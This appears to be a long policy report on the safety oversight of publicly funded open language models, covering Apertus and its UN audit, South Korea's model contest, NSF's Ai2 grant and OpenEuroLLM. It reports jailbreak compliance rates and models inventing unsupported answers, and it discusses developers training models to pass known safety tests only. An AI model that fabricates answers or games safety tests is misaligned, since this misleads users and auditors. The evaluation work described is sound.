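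The first half of the argument is right about determined attackers, but most people who misuse a chatbot won't retrain it. The developers' approach leaves the hardest safety work to the users with the least expertise, and most small organisations that install a chatbot won't build good filters.

Apertus's developers ran safety tests, including HarmBench, a standard set of requests for harmful help. The 70-billion-parameter assistant complied with 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of requests with human-written jailbreaks. Its overall score was 31.9%. Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size did worse, at 38.8%, but eight of the other eleven fully open models in the comparison did better. EuroLLM-22B, a smaller European model, scored 8%, so a model can be fully open without being this weak at resisting harmful requests.

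The developers also tested dangerous requests by hand, including some about chemical and biological weapons and about propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing that would have justified delaying the release, and they don't explain what would have. California's law would at least require a large frontier developer to write down its threshold.

### The UNICC and EPFL audit

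*Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest safety evidence on Apertus in use. It evaluates a question-answering system built on Apertus by the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides technology to UN bodies. Before each answer, the system searches a collection of World Bank documents and gives relevant passages to the model, which is supposed to answer from them or refuse.

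UNICC and an EPFL laboratory tested this system before its public release. They then replaced Apertus with GPT-5, kept the search system the same, and asked the same questions.

| Test | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (HarmBench, official judge) | 2.19% | 0% |
| Complied with harmful requests (HarmBench, second judge) | 12.81% | 0.31% |
| Refused questions on unrelated subjects | 35.0% | 86.5% |
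| Refused borderline questions that the documents couldn't answer | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Answered correctly from one document | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Answered correctly on the test that included combining passages | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Failed to correct a false premise | 92.7% | 81.8% |

#### Two judges, two results

HarmBench's official judge is a small model that classifies each answer as harmful or not. It couldn't process long answers and returned errors on 47.5% of Apertus's. It flagged seven of the 320 answers as harmful, a rate of 2.19%, which is accurate only if every answer it couldn't process was safe.

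Dandapani and colleagues therefore had a larger model, Llama 3.3, judge all 320 answers. It flagged 41 (12.81%) as harmful, including 31 that the official judge had failed to read. One person checked 46 of Llama's verdicts and agreed with 42. In the other four, Llama had misclassified a safe answer as harmful, so the true figure may be somewhat below 12.81%, but 12.81% is still a far better estimate than 2.19%. The paper's methods section names the second judge as the source of the headline result, but the abstract gives only the gap based on the official judge.

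The paper also compares the deployed system's 2.19% with 31.9%, which it presents as the rate at which Apertus complies with direct requests without UNICC's system. In the developers' table, 31.9% is the overall score, including jailbreaks, and the rate for direct requests is 10.3%. The audit used HarmBench's requests unmodified, so 10.3% is the fairer comparison. Against that rate, UNICC's system cut harmful answers by about four-fifths on the official judge's count, but may not have cut them at all on the second judge's. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but it undermines the claim that the deployed system is ten times safer than the model alone.

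#### Answers that should have been refusals

For a public institution, the other failures may matter more. When the testers asked which character Richard Wilson played in the British sitcom *One Foot in the Grave*, Apertus answered that the documents didn't mention it, but that he was "definitely" Martin Plimpington. The correct answer is Victor Meldrew. Few people would ask that question of a World Bank archive, but the testers also asked about a Nigerian livestock project that wasn't in the documents. Apertus described a different Nigerian project and cited a real file, an error that a busy official could easily miss.

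Apertus also attached correct figures to the wrong places. In one answer about climate grants, it attributed the Comoros's figure to Madagascar and Mozambique's to the Comoros. The exact rates of correct answers are uncertain, because the two models that graded the answers agreed with a human checker less than 60% of the time. Both graders still scored GPT-5 well above Apertus.

The false-premise test used 110 questions of the form "Given that X, what is Y?", where X contradicted the documents. Apertus failed to correct the error in 92.7% of them and GPT-5 in 81.8%, so this is largely a weakness of the technology as a whole. On the few questions where each system gave the right answer when the premise was true, the rates were almost equal, at 53% and 54%. Neither system was measurably more likely to accept a falsehood with a left-wing slant than one with a right-wing slant.

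Each of the audit's tests consisted of a single question, and most were in English. The audit therefore provides little evidence about Apertus's safety in other languages, even though the model's main selling point is its range of languages.

#### Was it independent?

Dandapani and colleagues call their evaluation independent, but three of the six authors work for UNICC, which built the system under test and wanted to release it. The other three are from EPFL, including Martin Jaggi. *Apertus*, the first technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists Jaggi as one of the project's three leads and Bettina Messmer, another author of the evaluation, as a member of the core team. In its announcement, EPFL (2026) calls the work a "joint evaluation", which is more accurate.

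This was in effect a careful self-assessment by a builder and its customer. It is valuable because builders know where to look, and because the two published results that make their own model look bad, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted a whitewash.

The concern is more with the paper's interpretation of its results. It concludes that the gaps seem to reflect the immaturity of the safeguards and search controls around Apertus, "not the base model itself". But the authors put both models into the same system so that differences in the search software couldn't explain the results. That leaves the models, the safety training each came with, and any filters OpenAI runs on its own servers as possible explanations. The Apertus team did Apertus's safety training. An outsider might have said so more bluntly, and might also have put the 12.81% figure in the abstract.

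The authors published their code and test pipeline, and the paper includes many of the instructions given to the judges. Since Apertus's weights are also public, a sceptic can rerun the tests, replace a judge or add questions. This largely addresses the concern that the authors miscounted or hid bad answers. It does less to address concerns about their choice of tests, and it helps only if someone without a stake in the result takes the time to check. It also gives nobody the power to make EPFL act on the findings. UNICC could refuse to launch its own system, but Apertus was already public.

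### What the rules cost, and a year of use

Apertus is weaker than the best open-weight models of its size. In the developers' own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0 in coding against 85.7 for Llama 3.3, and 55.2 in reasoning against 80.8. It did better than Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's least spoken national language.

Some of this gap comes from the data rules. In an experiment with the smaller model, the developers removed post-training data whose licences didn't clearly allow reuse, and the average score fell from 0.466 to 0.435. Nearly all of the loss came from one exam-style test of general knowledge. The developers accept this loss as part of responsible development. They didn't train a full-size model without the rules for comparison, so the rules' total effect on performance is unknown.

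Other causes probably matter more for coding and mathematics. Most of the rival models, unlike Apertus, had an extra round of training on problems with checkable answers. Ai2's OLMo 2, a fully open model with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 71.0 in reasoning, so publishing everything evidently doesn't have to lead to results as low as Apertus's.

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in the first year, fewer than Llama 3.1-8B had in a single month. Better measures are the more than a hundred adapted versions and the 70 or more outside deployments known to Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community. AI Singapore built one of the adapted versions for Southeast Asian languages, and chose Apertus partly because it could find out exactly what data the model was trained on.

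Users' opinions of Apertus vary by task. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most because it handles sensitive papers in several languages. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with the model, often prefers it for such tasks, and its head of deep learning told Swissinfo, "We're not doing charity." A colleague estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes how Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

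Liip, a Zurich agency, tried Apertus in a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the city, and has so far kept it out of client work. Liip found that version 1.5 refuses more often when it lacks information, but still adds claims that the sources don't support. UNICC and EPFL found something similar. This fault is more serious for a resident asking about a permit, who may never notice it, than for a translator who checks the output.

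Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, says in EPFL's announcement that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" but about trustworthy AI that others can build on. By that standard, Apertus can be weak at mathematics but should not invent answers. The announcement of version 1.5 lists new abilities but reports no safety results.

Lack of computing power can't be the reason. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that the allocation is contested. The whole UNICC and EPFL audit used about 2,200 prompts, which need negligible computing compared with 6 million hours of chip time. The main expense was staff time to design the tests and read the answers, and the tests now exist. The team could run them on every new version before releasing it.

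## South Korea's national model contest

Unlike the Swiss supercomputing centre, which helped to build the model it was paying for, South Korea's government leaves development to companies. It gives them processors and data, has judges score their models, and drops the weakest teams. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched this contest in June 2025 and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

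Five teams started, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. The Korean technology news site Digital Today reported that the ministry planned to hold a round about every six months and be down to two teams by December 2026. The main prize is computing power. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026), whose title uses the project's Korean nickname, reports that the ministry promised each team that survived the second round about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) to lease. A prize that large gives a company more reason than a modest research grant would to show the judges things it would normally keep secret.

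### What the judges could see

The first round ended in January 2026. According to Digital Today, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) counted for 40 of the 100 points, outside experts' opinions for 35, and users' opinions for 25.

Half of the 40 benchmark points came from 13 widely used international tests. Another ten came from comparisons with a leading foreign model that each team was trying to match. The last ten came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), the only benchmark that covered safety. The NIA worked with the national AI Safety Institute on the safety portion, but the same ten points also covered mathematics, general knowledge, long texts and reliability.

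The users were 49 AI professionals, including startup heads, who tried websites built with the models and rated their usefulness and running costs. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

The ten experts, who came from industry, universities and research institutes, had access to much more information than the users. They read each team's technical report and its training logs, which commercial labs rarely show to outsiders.

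A training log records how a model's errors changed from step to step, and it can reveal whether the model really started from nothing. A new model has random weights, so it gives every possible next token roughly the same probability. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the penalty for its first guesses is about

−log(1/100,000) ≈ 11.5.

The penalty then falls as the model learns. A model that starts from another company's finished weights already predicts well, so its penalty would be far lower from the first step. A dishonest team could falsify its logs, but it would have to invent weeks of records consistent with each other and with the finished model.

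### The rule on national origin

The ministry wanted this access mainly to check whether each model was Korean. Its rules required a domestic model that the team had designed and pretrained itself, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Teams could use open-source designs but had to train the weights from scratch. They also had to be free to run and develop the model without foreign control, disclose anything they borrowed, and comply with its licence.

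Naver Cloud did well enough on the benchmarks but failed to meet this requirement. The vision encoder in one of its models, which turns images into numbers that a language model can process, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver replied that it had built the core of its technology itself and that the encoder was only an "optic nerve". Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the team should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with its own data. Naver accepted its elimination and declined to re-enter. The ministry also eliminated NC AI for low benchmark scores.

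One critic of the rule, Kyung Hee University professor Kyung-jeon Lee, told Digital Today that what matters is whether a team has the right to modify and operate its model independently. Lee seems right about foreign control, because Alibaba can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded under an open licence. But a team that borrows weights may not know what data produced them, and it may be unable to rebuild them if someone finds a flaw. The ministry's rule protects against these problems, though it also forces teams to spend money remaking parts that already work.

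Before the January decision, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of another AI startup, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Ko posted the accusation publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Upstage responded with a public verification, and Ko apologised. The dispute ended within about two weeks of the teams' public presentations on 30 December.

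This check took little time or effort, and it worked because an outsider could examine the model and Upstage had the evidence to respond. Competitors also had much more reason to look for borrowed weights, which could get a rival disqualified, than for unsafe answers.

### How little safety counted

In the second round in August 2026, the NIA test grew to 15 points but covered seven subjects: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists the subjects without separate weights. If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about two points out of 100.

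The experts could reward safety too. LG AI Research got some credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). But the ministry announced only combined NIA scores, which don't show how any model did on safety. News reports of the criteria describe a minimum standard for independence but none for safety. A team could therefore have offset a poor safety result with a slightly better mathematics score.

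A funder can get deep access to a company's training, but it will use that access to check what it cares about. The ten experts spent much of their effort on where the weights came from. They could instead have asked which harmful texts each team had filtered out, or which safety tests the earlier versions had failed.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, a 2025 study by Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University, tested ten models in the main languages of six countries. It classed eight of them as "sovereign", meaning that domestic companies or institutions had developed them as national alternatives to the dominant American models, usually in line with government plans or with public money. The eight included older models from Naver and LG, but none of the contest entries. The other two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B, served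 as a baseline.

The researchers first tested whether national models are better at answering questions about their own countries. They used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each language, many from citizenship tests and school exams. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o got 87.6% right, Naver's model 71.7% and LG's much smaller model 44.8%. A Thai model and a Nordic model, both made by training Llama3-8B further on local text, did slightly worse than Llama3-8B itself on questions about Thailand and Norway.

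Fifteen native speakers also rated longer answers without knowing which model had written them. Naver's model did better in these ratings, beating GPT-4o on cultural fit when continuing a Korean novel, though not when answering questions about Korean customs.

To test safety, the researchers wrote ten harmful requests on subjects such as crime and self-harm and put each into 75 ready-made jailbreak prompts, which produced 750 answers per model. Llama3-8B complied 15.6% of the time. The home-grown models complied between 32.2% and 73.6% of the time, and the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama complied about two to three times as often as the original.

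Chae and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of cultural fit can lead developers to neglect safety. They found that these models were easier to jailbreak, but did not establish why. Retraining on local text may have accidentally weakened the safeguards, or the smaller developers may have had less money for safety work. The study also used only ten underlying requests and one method of attack, and the models are now old.

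Even so, the study is good evidence that being a national model does not make a model safe. The ministry should have known about the risk, since its own research programmes helped fund the study.

### Motif and the missing scores

The second round raised the question of who holds the ministry to account. Because the ministry had eliminated two teams in January instead of one, it added a team, the startup Motif Technologies. It later eliminated Motif even though Motif's model had scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside index that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

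| Team | Outside index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to four points in the contest. The complaint is weak because the ministry divided every team's index score by four, as the index was worth 25 of the 40 benchmark points.

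The user scores are more troubling. Without them, Motif would have come second and LG last. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing. The question was fair because SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea and Motif is not. The ministry defended the weight it gave to users by saying that it wanted models people would actually use and that the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand.

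The ministry was slow to publish the figures in the table. When it named the winners on 18 August, it gave only averages and gaps. The vice minister said the differences were so small that naming the leader in each category would do little good and might affect the other companies (Asia Business Daily, 2026). Two days later the ministry published the top score in each category. It released all the figures on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*).

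The worry about harm to companies has some basis, since Ryu later admitted that elimination had left a stigma. But the teams were competing for public money, and the main loser was the team that wanted the scores published. Publishing them also let people see how much the user tests had mattered, which they couldn't have worked out from the averages.

Motif filed a formal objection with a six-page statement. The agency that handles such objections replied in September with only the result, "dismissed", according to Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 '기각' 한줄* (2026). The ministry said it would explain the decision to Motif separately. A company that has opened its training logs to a funder could reasonably expect written reasons in return.

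At a parliamentary hearing in October, lawmakers learned that five of the eight assessors who chose the extra team had also judged earlier stages of the contest, and that three of those five had sat on the panel for the round that removed Naver and NC AI. 최 (2026), in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, reported that the agency's head promised to review repeat appointments. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small country with few experts on large models, and it can make judgements more consistent, but it can also let one small group's opinions about what makes a good model decide several rounds.

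### Checking how a model got its score

Another dispute in August was about teams training their models to do well on particular tests. Industry sources said an American data company had approached contestants with material that could raise their scores on certain benchmarks. Artificial Analysis investigated at the ministry's request and found no sign that any team had systematically memorised answers.

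An industry source pointed out in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서, 2026) that Artificial Analysis has access only to a model's answers, not its training data. The ministry's experts had better access, and Ryu said their review also found no unfairness, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). But logs of a model's errors don't show what was in its training data. To settle the question, the experts would have needed the data itself, or at least a full list of the sources used after pretraining.

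Safety tests have the same problem. If developers know which harmful requests the testers will use, they can train the model to refuse those requests but not similar ones. An auditor who sees only the test answers would find it hard to tell this from a real improvement.

### From prizes to shares

Motif scored 47 points on the outside index, about 75% of the best foreign score of 63 and far below the target of 95% of that score. By August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was asking whether the ministry's evaluation system, designed a year and a half earlier, could still be valid when AI was changing every three to six months.

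After weeks of rumours that the contest would end, the ministry said it would continue with LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The ministry has been working out the criteria for that round with the three companies, as an official told 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Consulting them makes sense because they know the technology best, but they are unlikely to ask for a difficult safety test that might eliminate them. If the ministry wants such a test, it will have to insist on it, as it did with the rule on independence.

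The government is also planning a separate, much larger project to build a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government has set aside 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion for training data, and that companies must match the public money with private investment. Bae told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving the project to the contest's two finalists, but chose an open call to avoid favouring particular companies. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that when a lawmaker asked for the planning documents, Bae said some of the meetings had no minutes.

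This time the state intends to buy shares, though it hasn't decided whether to set up a new company to do so. A large shareholder can demand things a funder can't, such as board seats and a say in whether to release a model. But the government also wants to share the returns with the public, so it would have a financial reason not to delay a release for more safety testing.

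## Research grants for open models: Ai2 and OpenEuroLLM

South Korea pays companies through a contest and plans to buy shares in its next project. A more traditional approach is to give research money to institutes and universities that promise to publish what they make. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of US federal support for basic research at universities, took this approach in August 2025 with Ai2, the Seattle nonprofit behind the Olmo models. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million.

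The project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), will produce open models that can handle text, images and other data for scientists. Four universities are taking part. NSF is providing its share through a cooperative agreement, which runs until July 2030 and lets officials be more involved than an ordinary grant would.

### What Ai2 has built

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reported in May that the project's computing cluster, which uses NVIDIA's B300 chips, was coming into operation. Ai2 had already released several models with the project's support. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists the Olmo 3 language models from November 2025, followed by Molmo 2, which analyses video, and a family of coding agents. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a new design, came out in March 2026. In some cases it matched earlier models with about half as much training data.

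In October 2026, Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The release suggests Ai2 is preparing to train bigger models.

### What NSF requires

NSF made the award through a programme for equipment, data sets and computing projects that cost between $20 million and $100 million. NSF's call for proposals, *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023), seems to have been written with physical projects in mind, since it has rules on American-made steel, environmental effects and work in Antarctica. Applicants also had to submit a detailed execution plan with a section on risk, but that section mostly concerns the risk of finishing late or over budget.

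Most of the continuing duties come from NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions (CA-FATC)* (2024), which apply to the agency's cooperative agreements generally. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) adds rules for mid-scale projects. The table lists the main requirements from both documents.

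| Subject | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|
| Openness | Share data with other researchers at little or no cost; make papers publicly available within 12 months |
| Management | Follow an agreed execution plan; report every year; admit NSF staff for site visits |
| Money | Get approval for contracts above $250,000; keep financial records; arrange audits |
| Research conduct | Train researchers in ethics; keep a conflict-of-interest policy; protect human subjects |
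| Security | Describe its computer security within 90 days of the start; report breaches of personal data |

The table uses the May 2024 edition of NSF's general terms. OMAI began under a May 2025 revision, and NSF has revised the terms twice since, so some details may differ.

None of these requirements obliges Ai2 to test whether a model gives dangerous help, or to let an outsider audit it. NSF officials can add conditions to an individual award, so OMAI's agreement could require either. But the award's public abstract, as reproduced by HigherGov, a database of federal awards, doesn't mention safety. It emphasises reproducibility, transparency, open data and "open and evolving evaluations", which could include safety tests or only science exams.

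Research awards can carry safety conditions. NSF sets them for some risky biology, including a risk plan that it must approve. For AI, the nearest equivalent in the general terms is a secrecy clause, under which a lead researcher who fears that results might need to be classified should promptly tell NSF. The clause could cover a model that turned out to be good at designing weapons, but only if the researcher tested for this ability or found it by chance.

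#### Is openness compulsory?

The general terms require less openness than OMAI's publicity suggests. NSF expects researchers to share data but only "encourages" them to share software. A model's weights are numbers that software produces from data, and the terms don't classify them as either. A recipient could therefore argue that it doesn't have to release them.

Ai2 probably couldn't make that argument, because the proposal that NSF approved is part of the award. If Ai2 promised in the proposal to publish its weights and training data, as the abstract implies, then doing so is a condition of the grant. A promise to run safety tests would be binding in the same way, so a funder could get a binding testing plan by asking applicants to include one in their proposals.

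NSF has also been tightening its data rules. According to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*, researchers should now archive datasets under persistent identifiers (permanent reference codes) instead of entering them directly in project reports. That would help an auditor identify the exact dataset a developer used.

Data-sharing plans can become outdated, especially when a model's developers choose much of their data halfway through. CASC (2026), an association of academic computing centres, objected in September that NSF's proposed rules didn't say how or when to update these plans, and asked NSF to require yearly updates where parts of a plan can't be settled at the start. CASC also said that vague new definitions elsewhere in the proposal would add to institutions' paperwork. Safety conditions should define their terms too,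 because a university can't reliably comply with a duty to test "adequately" if nobody has defined the word.

### What the single audit examines

Federal rules require Ai2 to arrange an independent audit, but it covers the organisation's finances. An organisation that spends $1 million or more of federal award money in a year generally needs a "single audit", which covers all its federal awards. The auditor checks the accounts, the controls over federal money and whether the organisation followed the rules that materially affect its main federal programmes.

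If Ai2 charged a programmer's salary to OMAI while the programmer worked on something else, a federal single audit might well catch it. The auditor would have no reason to know if an Olmo model gave someone instructions for making a nerve agent, because the accounts would still be correct.

The single audit could still help enforce a safety duty. If NSF made testing a condition of the award, it could ask auditors to confirm that the recipient had run the required tests and filed the results before each release. An accountant can check dates and signatures, but NSF would have to find and pay someone who understands language models to judge whether the tests were any good.

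The public gets much less information from the required reports. At the end of the project, Ai2 must write a summary for general readers, usually two or three paragraphs long. NSF posts it as submitted, with a disclaimer that the agency hasn't endorsed the content. The annual reports are more detailed, but they are meant to show progress to the funder.

### How much power NSF still has

NSF is committing the money in stages. Its award record for *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* gives an estimated total of $75 million, of which the agency had committed $18.1 million. HigherGov's copy, last updated in November 2025, shows the same amount committed, so 76% of the public money was still to come at that point.

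NSF pays each further instalment only after accepting Ai2's annual report, and payment also depends on available funds, satisfactory progress and any special conditions of the award. Because NSF can withhold money, this arrangement counts as accountability in Bovens's sense.

NSF can also change the rules during the project, because it applies new editions of its general terms to funding amendments on existing agreements as well as to new awards. If it added a safety-testing clause to the next edition, the clause could apply to OMAI from the next instalment of funding rather than from a new project in 2030.

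Under the general terms, the programme officer may request extra work only within the scope of the award, and may not suggest changes that alter its cost or duration. This protects researchers from officials who keep adding demands. But an officer who became worried about a model in 2027 might need a formal amendment to get a substantial new test, and NSF might have to pay for the test.

NSF's programme pays to build infrastructure but not to operate or maintain it afterwards. Testing a model before release might be covered, because the programme allows checks that the infrastructure works, but monitoring for misuse after release would probably need other money. NSF also required applicants to estimate the cost of disposing of what they built. That makes sense for a laboratory instrument, but model weights can't be disposed of once thousands of people have downloaded them.

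### NVIDIA as funder and supplier

NVIDIA is paying for slightly more than half of OMAI, which runs on NVIDIA's chips. Ai2 (2025) named two other suppliers when it announced the award: Cirrascale, which manages the cluster, and Supermicro, which provides computing equipment.

This gives Ai2 advanced hardware that a nonprofit would struggle to afford, and gives scientists free models. NVIDIA also benefits when researchers build tools around its chips, and when organisations run open models on their own machines instead of renting closed ones. It doesn't need to interfere in Ai2's research to get these benefits.

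However, NVIDIA would have a conflict of interest if it tried to hold Ai2 to account. A funder should be willing to delay the release of a model it worries is dangerous, but chip suppliers such as NVIDIA generally gain from wider use. According to MacCarthy, NVIDIA has also campaigned to keep open-weight models out of federal pre-release testing.

NSF's rules deal with ordinary conflicts of interest in purchasing. For a contract above $250,000 that NSF hasn't already approved in the budget, a recipient must explain how it chose the supplier and how much competition there was. These rules may not cover NVIDIA's contribution. NSF's programme accepts only projects with a total cost below $100 million, but OMAI's combined funding is $152 million. HigherGov also lists no non-federal money in the award. NVIDIA's $77 million therefore seems to be outside the cooperative agreement, and NSF mentions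 no conditions on it in its announcement.

If so, the public terms formally govern only about half the funding. Both halves pay for the same project, though, and Ai2 could hardly publish only the publicly funded part of a model. A future safety condition should still cover every model the project releases, regardless of who paid for the training run. Otherwise a developer could avoid the condition by charging a training run that wouldn't meet it to the private donor.

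### What Ai2 discloses and tests by choice

Ai2 publishes far more than the general terms require. For Olmo 3, it released the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report, according to *Olmo 3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the developers. Anyone can read Ai2's training logs, whereas South Korea's ministry showed its teams' logs to ten experts.

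Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used Olmo to study why models sometimes accept a fact when it is stated one way but not when it is stated in an equivalent way. He and his co-authors traced this partly to how often the people or things involved appeared in the training data, which they could count only because Olmo's training data is open.

Ai2 estimates that, in some cases, 82% of training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. Companies usually keep that work private, but it may include the records most revealing to an auditor, such as those of a filter that failed or a version that became less safe after further training. Ai2 argued in July 2026 that fully open models are essential to independent scrutiny, though, as with Apertus, someone still has to carry out that scrutiny.

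Olmo 3 is well below the legal thresholds for stricter duties. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and its developers pretrained it on about 6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

That is about 1% of the American states' threshold and 12% of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, so Ai2's safety work on the model is largely voluntary.

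Ai2 included examples of refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks in Olmo 3's post-training, and tested the model on HarmBench and other standard safety tests. This goes further than the Apertus team, which left jailbreak resistance to whoever deploys its model. But Ai2 chose the tests, ran them and reported the scores itself. Its main results tables average several safety tests into one score, which can hide a serious weakness on one subject.

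Regular testing will become more important as the models change. Ai2 says it is investing in agents that can plan, use tools and act on their own. An agent that misunderstands a request might delete a researcher's files, not just give a bad answer. In its May 2026 account of the project, Ai2 describes progress in video analysis, efficiency and web search, but gives no safety results.

### OpenEuroLLM

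The European Union is supporting a similar effort by a much larger group. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres, led by Charles University in Prague. Its budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The project also uses Europe's shared public supercomputers, so the cash budget understates the public contribution.

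The consortium aims to build models for all the EU's official languages and several others. It has promised to publish its models, software, data and evaluations, and to work within the EU's AI rules. Openness is therefore a central aim, as it is for OMAI. The promise to comply with the AI Act adds little where the act already requires compliance. It would matter most for an exempt model, if the Commission held the consortium to the act's duties as a condition of the grant.

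OpenEuroLLM's early releases are far from triggering those duties. In 2025 it worked with HPLT, a related European data project, to publish small reference models in 38 languages. Each has about 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. That works out at roughly 1.3 × 10^21 operations, about 1% of the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. These models help researchers compare training data across languages, and a full safety audit of each would be a poor use of money.

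A large multilingual assistant should be tested much more, and dividing the project among partners could make it harder to say who is responsible. One partner may filter the Finnish data, another may run the training and a third may test the answers. If nobody tests jailbreaks in Maltese, each partner can reasonably say it was someone else's job. The Commission could avoid this by making one named partner responsible for approving each release.

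The Commission has its own conflict of interest, because it funds OpenEuroLLM and also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It would have to investigate a project it had promoted. The project also has close ties to a supplier. AMD makes the main chips in Finland's LUMI supercomputer and owns Silo AI, which helps lead the consortium. An outside auditor would be useful even if every partner acted in good faith.

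### When the government buys a model instead

American agencies that buy a language model can ask for documents that NSF's general terms don't require from a grantee. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order telling agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

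Under the memorandum, an agency should obtain at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card with basic facts about the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

For some purchases, the agency can seek more detail about training, evaluations and changes made by other companies. The order also calls for contracts that let the agency charge a vendor for the cost of removing its product if the vendor breaks the neutrality rules.

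These documents are mainly meant to help an agency judge a model's neutrality and accuracy. They are not a safety audit, and a vendor could supply all four without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. The order also discourages agencies from demanding model weights and other sensitive technical information. Ai2 already publishes much of what a vendor could keep secret.

A vendor, however, owes its documents to a customer. A federal office that downloads Olmo for free has no sales contract under which it could demand a missing test or a correction from Ai2. If a company sells the same office a chatbot built on Olmo, the company would have to provide the documents, and could take many of them from Ai2's website.

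NSF could add the same four items to its grant terms for anyone who uses its money to release a language model. Ai2 could probably meet most of the requirement with what it already publishes. The reporting channel might take the most work, because someone would have to read the complaints, and under the current programme NSF wouldn't pay for that once the model was finished.

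## LAION-5B, a nonprofit's open dataset

Ai2 and the Apertus team publish their training data so that outsiders can inspect it. Outsiders inspected LAION-5B, a free collection of links to 5.85 billion captioned images, and found that some links led to child sexual abuse material. By then the collection had been public for almost 21 months, and companies had trained image generators on it.

LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, published LAION-5B. Its members founded it as an association in July 2021, according to LG Hamburg (2024), a judgment of Hamburg's regional court. Its stated purpose is to promote research and education. LAION also trains models on public supercomputers, but LAION-5B is only a dataset, so the American state laws and the EU's duties for model providers wouldn't cover its release even today.

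### How LAION built it

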